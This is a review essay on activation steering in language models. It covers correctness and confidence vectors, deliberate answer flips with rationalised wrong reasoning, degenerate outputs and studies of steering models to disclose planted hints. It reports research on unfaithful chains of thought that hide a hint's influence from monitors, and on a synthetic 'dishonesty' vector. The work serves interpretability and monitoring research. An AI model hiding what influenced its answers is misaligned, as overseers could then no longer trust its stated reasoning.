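A linear probe could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the response. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Nwadike and colleagues then built steering vectors from probe weights, from differences between mean activations, and by direct optimisation. They tested these vectors at different token positions and strengths, in the attention heads and other parts of the model.

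None of the steering experiments reliably improved correctness. In the attention-head experiments, each on 256 test problems, mean-difference vectors fixed 5 wrong answers and broke 4 correct ones, while directly optimised vectors fixed 5 and broke 3. Probe vectors applied to all 22 attention heads fixed 3 and broke 7. The steered models also moved from solvable positions to dead ends about as often as they moved from dead ends to solvable positions.

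Even the split of 3 against 7 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.34). The samples are too small to rule out a small benefit. With 5 fixes and 4 breaks, the 95% interval for the net change runs from about −2 to +3 points. A large benefit is unlikely, though one might have hoped for it given how well a probe can read the signal.

Direct optimisation is the most informative of the three methods. Nwadike and colleagues adjusted those vectors specifically to make a valid final answer more probable in a fixed text, but the steered model did no better when it wrote a fresh response. Raising the probability of one valid answer is evidently not enough to make the model find a valid answer itself.

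Steering more often did not help either. On 512 problems, Nwadike and colleagues compared steering once before the first move, before every move, and at several kinds of position throughout the response. The more they steered, the more answers changed, and most of the additional changes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

A tiny model trained on one game may not behave like a general language model, so the study is better evidence about the idea of a correctness vector than about typical flip rates. Like the medical results, it suggests that information can be easy to read from the activations without providing a direction for steering.

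### Steering a reasoning model's confidence

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) wanted to control when a model stops checking its work, not to raise its accuracy. They studied three reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained on that larger model's outputs). The models proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping, but about 87% of responses contained only one distinct answer.

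Cheng and colleagues built a vector by asking each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 immediately after a proposed answer. They subtracted the mean activation at low ratings from the mean at high ratings. Adding the vector made the models more likely to settle on an answer, and subtracting it made them more likely to reconsider.

They then took 500 proposed answers from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and had the model continue from each, applying the vector to every new token. Unlike most of the work described so far, the study includes flip counts for an unsteered rerun.

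| Model | Steering | Breaks | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | None (rerun) | 7.75 | 2.25 |
| Olmo 3 | Towards confidence, α = 0.5 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Olmo 3 | Towards doubt, α = −0.5 | 34 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 | None (rerun) | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen 3 | Towards confidence, α = 0.25 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Towards doubt, α = −0.5 | 209 | 3 |
| R1 distilled Qwen | None (rerun) | 8.25 | 5.75 |
| R1 distilled Qwen | Towards confidence, α = 0.25 | 7 | 8.75 |
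| R1 distilled Qwen | Towards doubt, α = −0.25 | 48 | 13 |

(Fractions appear because most conditions average over four continuations from each starting point.)

Mild steering towards confidence produced between 7 and 8 breaks in 500 continuations, against 3 to 8 without any steering.

However, the experiment gave steering few chances to change an answer. Each continuation started after the model had already proposed an answer, and half started from the last proposal in the response, when the model was about to stop anyway.

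The damage grows faster than the steering strength. Steering Qwen 3 towards doubt broke 11 answers at α = −0.25 and 209 at α = −0.5. A vector built to separate final proposals from earlier ones had a similar effect on Olmo 3, breaking about 10 answers at α = 0.25 and 341 at α = 0.75, with no fixes. At the higher strengths, responses typically reach the length limit without giving an answer, so most of these breaks are malformed outputs and are weak evidence of how often a model that still writes normally would change its answer.

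Cheng and colleagues also tested milder steering on the questions where an answer was most likely to change. They selected correct proposals for questions that Olmo 3 had got wrong in another response. The model went on to give a wrong final answer in 7% of unsteered continuations and in 4% of those steered towards confidence at α = 0.75. They also selected wrong proposals for questions that the model had got right in another response. It recovered in 16% of unsteered continuations and in 11% with the same steering. Compared with no steering, mild steering towards doubt slightly raised both the rate of wrong final answers in the first group, to 9%, and the recovery rate in the second, to 18%.

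These differences are small but make sense. A vector that makes the model keep its answer prevents some correct answers from becoming wrong and some wrong answers from being corrected. Whether accuracy goes up or down then depends on how many of the proposed answers were already right, which the vector does not affect.

Steering from the start of a response is riskier than starting later. At a strength of only 0.1, it shortened responses by 8 to 20% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, averaged over the five benchmarks, although only the loss for Olmo 3 was clearly more than chance. When Cheng and colleagues waited for 5,000 tokens before steering, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.4 points. They suggest that early confidence makes the model skip checks on steps that the rest of the solution depends on. In one of the medical experiments, steering the first half of a response also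 lowered accuracy more than steering the second half, by 11.0 points compared with 7.0. But steering the whole response, including the first half, lowered it by only 7.0 points, so the difference may be noise.

### Flipping correct answers on purpose

Experimenters can deliberately choose a steering direction to turn correct answers into wrong ones. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* examines five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a conclusion follows from some premises. On most tasks, a probe at the last token before the model begins its reasoning could predict the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. The exception was logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most.

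The steering vector was the mean activation before the model eventually answered "yes" minus the mean before it eventually answered "no". The experimenters took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer at every token it generated, so every flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

The learned vector flipped answers more often than random vectors of the same length for every model and task. This comparison matters because the questions have only two possible answers. If steering only destroyed the model's ability to think about the question, the model would guess, and about half its guesses would differ from its original answers. Flip rates under random vectors did generally level off around 50%. The evidence that the learned vector controls the answer is therefore the gap between its flip rate and that of random vectors, not a 50% flip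 rate by itself. The gap was widest in the largest model of each family, where random vectors had less effect.

Direct steering had much less effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The learned vector flipped only negligibly more answers than random vectors did, even on a task where the probe predicted the answer well. The proposed explanation is that reasoning models form their answers while writing the chain of thought, so the activations before it matter less. This result covers only one model and one steering method, and the 32-billion-parameter models show that strong enough steering can still stop a reasoning model from answering.

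### How a wrong answer can look well argued

When steering flips an answer, the model usually gives reasoning for the new one. In one example from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. It stated a true premise and answered correctly without steering, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player, which would make the sentence plausible.

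In another case, the question said that the golfer Mel finished above Ada and asked whether Ada could plausibly have finished first. The steered model repeated the premise, took it to mean that Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. Because the conclusion follows from what the model wrote, a reader who checked only whether each step supports the next could easily miss the reversal.

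In other cases, the steered model reasons correctly but gives an answer that contradicts its reasoning. In one problem, a sports car is older than a jeep, and the jeep is older than a wagon. The steered model correctly worked out that the sports car is also older than the wagon, but then accepted the statement that the sports car is the newest.

Another language model classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 flipped answers. It labelled 47 as valid reasoning from at least one false premise, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, 108 as having both faults, and 5 as sound. Those 5 labels must be mistakes, because the answers were wrong. When the same model classified the sample again, 81.5% of its labels stayed the same.

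Roughly a quarter of the flipped answers came with coherent reasoning for the wrong conclusion. The sample mixes all steering strengths, and reasoning with both faults became relatively more common as the strength increased, so the share of coherent but wrong answers is probably higher under the mild steering someone would use in practice.

Such errors can arise because the vector acts on every token, so it can change a premise long before the model states its answer. The model then reads the false premise as part of its earlier text and reasons competently from it to the wrong conclusion. A separate test without steering supports this explanation. When the experimenters replaced the model's reasoning on questions about anachronisms with a version containing a subtle error, the model switched to the wrong answer in 52 to 78% of cases.

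The contradictory responses need a different explanation, because their written reasoning pointed to the right answer. The model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes. A simpler possibility is that the vector also directly influences the final "yes" or "no". Switching the steering off just before the final answer would help distinguish these two explanations, but the experimenters left that for later work.

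### When steering does make answers more accurate

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, used steering to greatly improve counting in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The task was to count between one and nine objects, which such models do surprisingly poorly. Probes could often read the correct count from the activations even when the model gave a wrong number.

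Researchers steered InternVL2-1B, a model of about 1 billion parameters, on four sets of synthetic images. On images that mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46%. On two other sets it rose by 6 to 8 points. Random vectors left accuracy unchanged at low strengths and reduced it at higher ones, so the steering vector's direction mattered.

The reason for the success lies in how they built the vector. The probe has a separate set of weights for each possible count. For every image, El-Shangiti and colleagues computed

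d = (w_true − w_given) / ‖w_true − w_given‖

where w_true is the set of weights for the correct count and w_given the set for the count that the model gave without steering. If the model answered 5 and the image shows 7 objects, the vector points from "5" towards "7". One has to know the correct answer to compute it.

The experiment tested whether these directions influence the answer, and it shows convincingly that they do. It does not provide a way to correct a model on questions whose answers have not been supplied. It also gives little evidence about how often steering turns correct answers into wrong ones. For an image that the model already counts correctly, the two sets of weights are the same and the formula gives no direction, so the answer should stay correct. Yet on one set of images, accuracy fell below the starting level at high strengths, so some correct answers did become wrong.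 The number is unknown because the results are given only as accuracies.

The low starting point also made a gain easier. From a baseline of 27%, even the fix and break rates of the mode-specific medical vector would produce a large one:

0.73 × 32.0 − 0.27 × 17.4 ≈ +18.7 points

The rates would be different for another model and task. But at a baseline of 65%, the same rates left accuracy unchanged, so a large improvement on a weak model is poor evidence that the vector would help a strong one.

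Whether steering succeeds seems to depend on whether the vector contains the answer to the particular question. The counting vectors contained the right answer, and the vectors that deliberately flipped yes-or-no answers contained the wrong one. Both moved the model towards a specified answer. A general correctness vector is the same whether the answer is B or D, so it can change how the model chooses but can't specify which option to choose.

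Changing how a model works can still improve its accuracy if it tends to overuse some behaviour. Nwadike and colleagues cite two studies in which steering did this by reducing excessive reflection and needless switching between approaches. They found no such benefit with their own vectors, although optimising a vector for correct answers should in principle have revealed it. Reflection is also sometimes necessary to reach the correct answer, as shown by the questions on which Olmo 3 recovered less often under confidence steering.

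El-Shangiti and colleagues also used their probes to estimate from the activations whether an answer is wrong. When this detector flags an answer, the program tells the model that its answer is wrong and asks for another count, without changing any activations. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and it raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6. It still turns some correct answers into wrong ones, because the detector sometimes flags a correct count. On the synthetic images, the model kept its count in 72 to 95% of these cases and changed it in the rest. Asking again about every image was worse for the smallest model, whose accuracy on the images with mixed colours and shapes fell from 26.5% to 23.5%.

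### Moving off a wrong answer is not the same as finding the right one

If steering moves a model off the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the model must switch to the right one, but on a four-option question it may switch to another wrong answer. If it picks one of the other three options at random, a wrong answer becomes correct one time in three, while a correct answer always becomes wrong. A vector that only causes random switches will therefore lower accuracy unless the model was doing no better than chance before steering.

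The medical results are not quite that bad. If steering moved wrong answers to random options, it would have to change nearly all of them to reach fix rates of around 30%. More likely, the correct option was already a close second on many of the questions, as it must have been in the overthinking cases, where the model gets most of its attempts right.

The distinction matters most for vectors meant to suppress a particular kind of answer, such as the one in *Beyond Bias Scores* that moved answers about social groups to "unknown". On religion questions where the context gave the answer, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%, so the vector turned at least 82% of the model's originally correct answers into wrong ones.

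## When does steering leave answers incomplete, repetitive or unreadable?

Strong enough steering stops a model from answering at all. In one 27-billion-parameter model, every response was coherent at the lowest strength tested, but only about 1% were coherent at five times that strength. The strength at which responses break down depends on the model, the direction of steering and the length of the response. The usual tests of knowledge and fluency can miss this breakdown.

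### What malformed outputs look like, and how detectors miss them

A response can run on until it reaches the token limit, repeat itself, turn into nonsense, or read well but never give an answer in the required format. These problems overlap, since a model stuck in a loop usually reaches the token limit too.

It is easy to check whether a response hit the token limit, but long, careful reasoning can hit it too. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026), which studies runaway reasoning rather than steering, therefore counts a response as looping only if it reaches the limit and keeps repeating the same content, even with small changes of wording. A response that repeats an equation but then ends normally is not a loop, and one that keeps reconsidering its answer without repeating itself gets a separate label. A higher limit might let the reconsidering model finish, but would only give the looping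 model room for more repetition.

In the plainest kind of loop, which *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) calls a tight loop, the model writes the same short phrase over and over until it runs out of tokens. A program can catch this by counting pairs of neighbouring words:

distinct-bigram ratio = different word pairs / all word pairs

A phrase of five different words repeated 20 times contains 99 pairs of adjacent words, of which only 5 are different, so the ratio of different pairs to all pairs is about 0.05. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Hongliang Liu, 2026), a study of steering along the directions of single neurons, treats text with a ratio below 0.30 as collapsed. The ratio doesn't detect a random jumble of words, which scores close to 1. It also depends on spaces between words, so Chinese text needs a count based on characters. This was a problem in the study because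 steering along one of the neurons switched the model from English to Chinese.

No single metric captures every way that steering can make answers incomplete, repetitive or unreadable. *Selective Steering* (2026) measured repetition and language consistency separately for angular steering, which rotates the activations towards a direction instead of adding a vector. Under one version of that method, gemma-2-2b scored 0.82 for repetition. Qwen2.5-3B repeated less, scoring 0.27, but its language consistency fell to 0.76 because its answers included text in other languages.

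Many experimenters also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. The rates of malformed output they report are therefore for steering combined with a partial remedy for repetition. The penalty can also damage outputs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that with a penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts by an unsteered model at one programming task ran to the maximum length with steadily worse syntax. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code.

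To detect nonsense that doesn't repeat, researchers mostly have another language model judge coherence, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the judges follow different instructions. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked the judge to check for relevance to the question and an absence of obvious confusion. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) also had the judge lower the score for hallucinations. One of their vectors was meant to make the model invent facts, so it could lower the coherence score by working as intended.

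A judge may also fail to give a usable score. Bas and Novak (2025) treated such cases as missing in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. If scoring fails more often on gibberish than on ordinary prose, which seems likely, averages that leave those cases out are too high.

A response can score well overall even if a small fault makes its answer unusable. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes steered outputs with nonsense symbols at the point of intervention and mostly coherent text after it. A judge might not penalize a few stray symbols in a long response, but the response has no answer to mark if those symbols replace the answer letter.

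The remaining failures are fluent responses with no recognisable answer, which are detected with a parser, the program that extracts the answer. The strictest parser in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* accepts only the exact requested form, such as "Answer: A", and may count a clear answer as a failure because of a small formatting difference, so the paper uses a more tolerant parser for its main results.

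The instructions in the prompt matter at least as much. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026), unsteered Mistral 7B scored about 20% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt contained only the question, and 64% with added instructions to work step by step and put the final number on a marked line. The paper attributes the gain to the format instruction, although working step by step may account for some of it. Either way, damage from steering would have been hard to measure against a baseline of 20%.

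A tolerant parser can err in the other direction by finding an answer where the model gave none. If it takes the last "(A)" or "(B)", it will extract an answer from a response that loops through the options until the length limit. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked a parser by hand on 500 responses from unsteered models. The parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with 0.9% false positives. The failures came from contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition. Strong steering can make repetition far more common, so a parser that passes this check on unsteered text should be checked again on steered text.

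### How quickly the text breaks down as strength rises

Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B at 16 layers at once and had a judge score its responses to 313 prompts. A response passed if its coherence score was above 50.

| Strength (α) | Responses that passed | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 |

At α = 3, the mean score implies that the 250 failing responses averaged somewhere between 8 and 20, far below the 50 needed to pass. The exact average depends on the scores of the 63 passing responses, which could range from 50 to 100.

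*Leverage Is Not Reach* measures collapse by relative strength η, so its thresholds can be compared across models. For each model, the experiment picked 24 neurons at random and added each neuron's output direction to the residual stream, increasing the strength until the text was repetitive enough to count as collapsed. In seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, this happened at an average η between 1.37 and 1.79, when the added vector was longer than the residual stream vector. In Gemma-3-4B, it happened at 0.31. The collapse was abrupt in all eight models.

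A push that leaves a Llama model writing normally could wreck a Gemma model's output, even after allowing for the size of the activations. The thresholds are only rough guides for other kinds of steering, because a vector averaged over many examples may behave differently from a single neuron's direction. They mark the point where text becomes severely repetitive, but answers can go wrong well before that. In the medical experiments, a push of about 0.17, far below the threshold for Llama, still changed many answers.

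Past a certain strength, stronger steering tends to weaken the intended effect as well as make the text worse. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate talk, deception and imitations of Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. The target trait usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly involving formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

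They also compared steering with prompting the model to play the part. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. On the target trait, steering did about as well as prompting in some categories, scoring 90.8 for personality traits against 87.9 for the prompted Llama, but for public figures it scored 51.4 against 89.1.

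This is a large drop in coherence and relevance, though it may be smaller at the best setting. The averages pool all trials, so they may include steering strengths well past the peak. The experiment also steered only layer 15, and another layer might have worked better for some behaviours.

Long outputs have a further problem because the model continues from its own broken text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B endlessly extends a sea story by Joseph Conrad, steered between calm and storm. Ordinary steering worsened an existing problem, as a judge classed 65% of passages as degenerate with it, compared with 50% without steering and 44% when a prompt set the weather.

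The judge labelled a broad range of passages degenerate, including fluent ones that drifted to other characters under twin moons and ones that repeated the word "sailors" a dozen times. Incoherent language increased more than any other category under ordinary steering.

Wei and colleagues then gave the model ten earlier passages and checked whether the next one was clean. With no corrective intervention, 82% of continuations were clean when all ten earlier passages were clean, and 28% when all ten were degenerate. Some of that gap could come from whatever broke the earlier passages, but it is consistent with the idea that malformed text leads to more malformed text. If so, a vector that seems safe in a test with 100-token answers may not be safe over a chain of thought of several thousand tokens.

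### Why knowledge and fluency scores can stay normal

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser". They scored 200 responses per persona for coherence, repeated this five times, and also ran three standard tests.

Steering towards a persona broke the text at lower strengths than steering away from it, and the text got worse faster as the strength increased. One proposed explanation is that an extreme persona takes the model further from the text it normally produces. A strength that is safe in one direction may therefore not be safe in the other.

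MMLU scores, which the early steering papers used to check for damage, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths where the model could no longer write coherently. This is probably because answering an exam question takes very few tokens, so errors have no time to build up.

Perplexity did little better. It measures how surprising a text is to the unsteered model, and a high value is supposed to indicate poor fluency. In Qwen, perplexity worsened about equally in both steering directions, although the effect on coherence differed between them. In Llama, it followed the collapse more closely, but not exactly. Broken text can score well because a loop becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions, and a clear response in an unusual voice can score badly.

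The third test, IFEval, measures whether a model follows explicit instructions. It requires more writing than MMLU, but its scores declined only modestly, and coherence had already collapsed at lower steering strengths. Anyone who wants explanations or worked solutions from a steered model therefore needs to test coherence on outputs of that length.

### How many answers to questions become unreadable?

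Few experiments report how many steered responses were truncated, looping or in the wrong format. Many papers on steered question answering give accuracy or flip rates without these counts, and the available counts come from very different set-ups. These range from the short answers in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, few of which were invalid, to Cheng and colleagues' strongest settings, where most broken responses had run out of tokens.

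*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* has the most systematic data on how such failures grow. Parse failures rose with steering strength even though the prompts included four worked examples, a fixed closing sentence and a warning that sticking to it was very important. The experiments raised the strength in steps of 2 up to 20 and stopped when no response could be parsed, which ended most of the series early.

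They also left out any setting with fewer than 20 readable answers, and calculated the flip rates for the rest from readable answers only. This is reasonable for testing whether the vector controls the answer, but the resulting rate is a poor measure of the total damage. Suppose steering leaves 40 of 200 originally correct answers readable, and 30 of those have flipped. The flip rate is 75%, but only 10 of the 200 answers are still readable and correct, so the break rate is 95%.

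Steered answers can be wrong even when few of them are malformed. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, steered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to say whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. On rules that the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The drop came from 298 false answers of "contradiction", all of them readable. In a Qwen model, steering even fixed the format of four answers that the parser could not read without it.

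### When broken text passes for a successful result

Suppose a steering vector is meant to make a model less honest, and a program scores each response by whether it is closer to a correct or an incorrect reference answer. A response that repeats one word fifty times is neither honest nor dishonest, but the program still scores it as closer to one of the two answers.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, ran into this problem. The study trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible but wrong ones, as a controlled form of "synthetic dishonesty". The difference between the two copies' average activations gave a dishonesty vector, which Zolfaghari added to the honest copy. The program compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These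 are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with 60 questions at each strength:

| Strength, in multiples of the average activation length | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses scored as incorrect | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |

In the last three columns, the score rises from 53% to 80%, about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the score rises almost as much at −1, where the vector pushes towards honesty, so the rise alone doesn't show that the vector works.

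The higher scores may reflect how the program treats gibberish. Zolfaghari read five responses per condition and found sensible answers without steering. With steering, most of Llama's responses were single tokens or short strings repeated dozens of times. The steering strengths were also close to or above the level at which Llama's text collapsed in *Leverage Is Not Reach*. Five responses per condition are too few to show how much of the effect gibberish explains, and Zolfaghari rightly draws no conclusion about whether the vector causes dishonesty. The changes in the other models were smaller, and none rose steadily with strength.

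Other scoring methods can also count unreadable text as a success. A program that looks for phrases of refusal will count gibberish as compliance because it contains none of those phrases. Wei and colleagues used a linear probe to rate how stormy a passage was, and added a coherence check because the probe alone could have given a degenerate passage a very high score.

Some tasks are scored strictly enough that broken text is unlikely to count as a success. *Leverage Is Not Reach* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model multiply two numbers when the prompt asks it to add them. The experiment counts a success only if the output is exactly the product, which a looping response is very unlikely to produce.

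Where no such scorer exists, experimenters can report results both with and without the broken responses. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) does this for a vector meant to shift a model between small-scale and large-scale thinking about social roles. In the condition with the strongest shift in Llama 3.1 8B, a judge classed 17 of 40 responses as degenerate. The shift was still visible in the other 23, so the degenerate responses don't fully explain it. The paper treats this as a sign that the model is sensitive to the vector, not as evidence of stable control. That seems right, since more than 40% of the responses were unusable.

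Broken text can also hide a real effect. At a fixed strength, another Llama neuron in *Leverage Is Not Reach* seemed only to destroy the output. Raising the strength in small steps scaled to the activations revealed a range in which the neuron changed the model's refusals while the text stayed coherent. Testing only one strong setting would have led to the wrong conclusion about that neuron, and the three right-hand columns above might do the same for the dishonesty vector.

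### Can a model recover while steering continues?

Sometimes a model goes off course and then restarts its answer, even though the vector is still acting on every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while boosting a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100.

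In one case, experimenters asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a proper explanation. A judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt was imperfect because it included a law of optics.

Such recoveries are rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and did better after restarting in 3.8%, or about half of the restarts. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and recovered in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering included a restart. Llama 3.3 70B is larger than most models that researchers have steered, and its size may explain the difference, but a comparison of five models from two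 families can't separate the effect of size from that of training or architecture.

The counts include only restarts marked by a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". They exclude cases where the model returns to the question without such a phrase, so the true recovery rate may be higher, particularly in the smaller models.

McKenzie and colleagues also varied the steering strength. Recovery peaked slightly below their usual setting, where the text had gone off topic but the model could still write. At higher strengths, the output turned into repetition. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact peak is uncertain because it rests on roughly two recoveries in about 226 responses (1.0%).

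When an unsteered model received the off-topic opening as if it had written it, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. Reading the off-topic text therefore seems to be enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less likely to succeed.

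In the other experiment, the steered model continued from an on-topic passage of the same length as its own corrected text. This helped, but the improvement after a natural correction was 2.1 times as large, so something besides the recent on-topic words seems to keep the model on topic. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not lower it, so the self-correction features probably contribute to recovery.

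An instruction in the prompt had a larger effect. When told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. About half of the restarts still led to recovery.

These experiments used prompts that asked for explanations, so they don't show how often a model recovers the correct answer to a question that has one. Restarts would also complicate marking. A response that gives a wrong answer, apologises and then gives the right one counts as a break only if the parser takes the first answer rather than the last. If the response hits the token limit before it reaches the right answer, the parser may record the abandoned answer as the final one.

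## Does steering make a model more likely to follow a planted hint?

Researchers have not shown that steering makes a model more likely to follow a planted hint. The most direct test used vectors meant to make models mention a hint, and on hard science questions the share of hinted answers hardly changed in any of three models. On an easier exam, the largest of the three gave the hinted answer 35% of the time with steering and 32% without, a difference that chance could explain. Steering has made models defer more to users in other settings, such as when a user pressed for a different moral judgement, but those tests did not involve a planted answer.

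### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Suppose an unsteered model follows the Stanford professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, and a steering vector makes the professor appear in the reasoning. The vector may have worked as intended by making the model write down an influence that was already there. But it may instead have drawn the model's attention to the hint. The model would then mention hints more often partly because it relied on them more often, and its answers would get worse because the hints point to wrong options. A third possibility is that the model now mentions the professor even when his opinion had no effect on the answer. Counting mentions alone would not distinguish these cases.

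The essay *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that sentences in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach its answer, and that models may leave hints out because mentioning them doesn't help. If so, a vector that makes the model mention a hint also adds a sentence that the model conditions on when it answers, so the hint could affect the answer a second time.

Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, reported that steering achieved "monitorability recovery rates" of up to 46%, with collateral effects below 5%. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 46% is a share of the responses that were unfaithful without steering, and the collateral effects are responses that were faithful without steering but unfaithful with it. They do not give the denominator for the 5%. If so, neither figure measures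 how often the model gave the hinted answer, and the 5% is not an upper limit on added hint-following, lost accuracy or malformed outputs.

### Mentions rose, but hint use barely moved

Nguyen and colleagues measured whether a model mentioned the hint separately from whether it gave the hinted answer. They steered Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. They tested all four hints (the professor, the metadata, the grading code and the insider tip) on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also tested the professor hint on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each combination of model, hint and dataset had between 129 and 165 test questions.

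They built the vectors in four ways. The contrastive vector is the difference between mean activations on responses that mentioned the hint and on responses that did not. The synthetic vector is the same difference computed from template texts. They optimised the other two directly, each with its own target text. One text acknowledges the particular hint. In the other, used for the generic version, the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem.

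In the table, hint use means the final answer is the hinted option, and acknowledgment means the model mentions the hint in its reasoning, whether or not it follows the hint. Hidden hint use is again a share of the hinted answers only. Each cell gives the rate first without the contrastive vector, then with it at α = 5. The GPQA rows pool the four hints, and the MMLU row covers only the professor hint.

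| Model and questions | Hint use | Acknowledgment | Hidden hint use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA | 63% → 64% | 52% → 51% | 39% → 40% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA | 41% → 41% | 47% → 48% | 46% → 41% |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA | 71% → 70% | 47% → 54% | 48% → 42% |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU | 32% → 35% | 62% → 89% | 31% → 5% |

With steering, only the largest model mentioned hints reliably more often. On GPQA, hint use did not rise along with acknowledgment, as would be expected if the vector worked by making the hint more prominent. Stronger steering did not increase hint use either. At α = 7.5, it was within one point of its unsteered level in all three models, although acknowledgment also changed little over the range of strengths tested.

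The most impressive result is on MMLU, where hidden use fell from about 10% of all responses (0.32 × 0.31) to about 2%, while openly acknowledged use rose from about 22% to 33%. The rise in acknowledged use accounts for 11 of the 27 points by which acknowledgment rose. The other 16 came from responses that chose a different option, where the model may have mentioned the professor only to disagree with him, or may have mentioned him although he did not influence the answer. On GPQA with the professor hint, acknowledgment rose from 55% to 62%, but nearly all of the gain came from responses that chose a different option, and hidden use fell only from 39% to 37%.

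Hint use on MMLU rose by about five of 160 questions. Even if exactly five answers had moved onto the hinted option and none had moved off it, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The GPQA results are more reliable, with about 550 responses per model. They are good evidence against a large increase in hint-following but weak evidence against an increase of two or three percentage points. If steering moved a fifth of the answers onto or off the hinted option, the 95% interval for the net change would be roughly ±4 points.

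The pooled figures also combine some large changes in opposite directions. In Qwen, hidden use fell from 38% to 24% with the professor hint and rose from 36% to 50% with the metadata hint. Each of these percentages is based on only 50 to 100 hinted answers, so some of the difference is probably noise.

Regressions, where a response stops mentioning the hint under steering, matter too. When Gemma-3 12B answered GPQA questions with the professor hint, 22% of all responses started to mention the hint under steering and 16% stopped. Since 45% had left it out at baseline, the recovery rate, the kind of rate that Occhipinti and colleagues use, is about 49%, slightly above the 46% in the earlier work. But about 29% of the responses that had mentioned the hint no longer did. On MMLU, the recovery rate is about 76% and the regression rate about 5%, which looks much more like the result of a vector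 with a specific effect.

Vectors built with one hint worked about as well on the others, which is evidence against each vector simply directing the model to the hint it was built from. A vector could still make the model attend to hints in general. The generic optimised vector is the most likely to do this, since its target text describes a decision to consider the hints, but the published figures for hint use are for the contrastive vectors. The optimised vectors are almost perpendicular to the contrastive ones, yet they increased mentions of hints by similar amounts, so it would help to know whether a random vector of the same length does too.

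### How many hinted answers are due to the hint?

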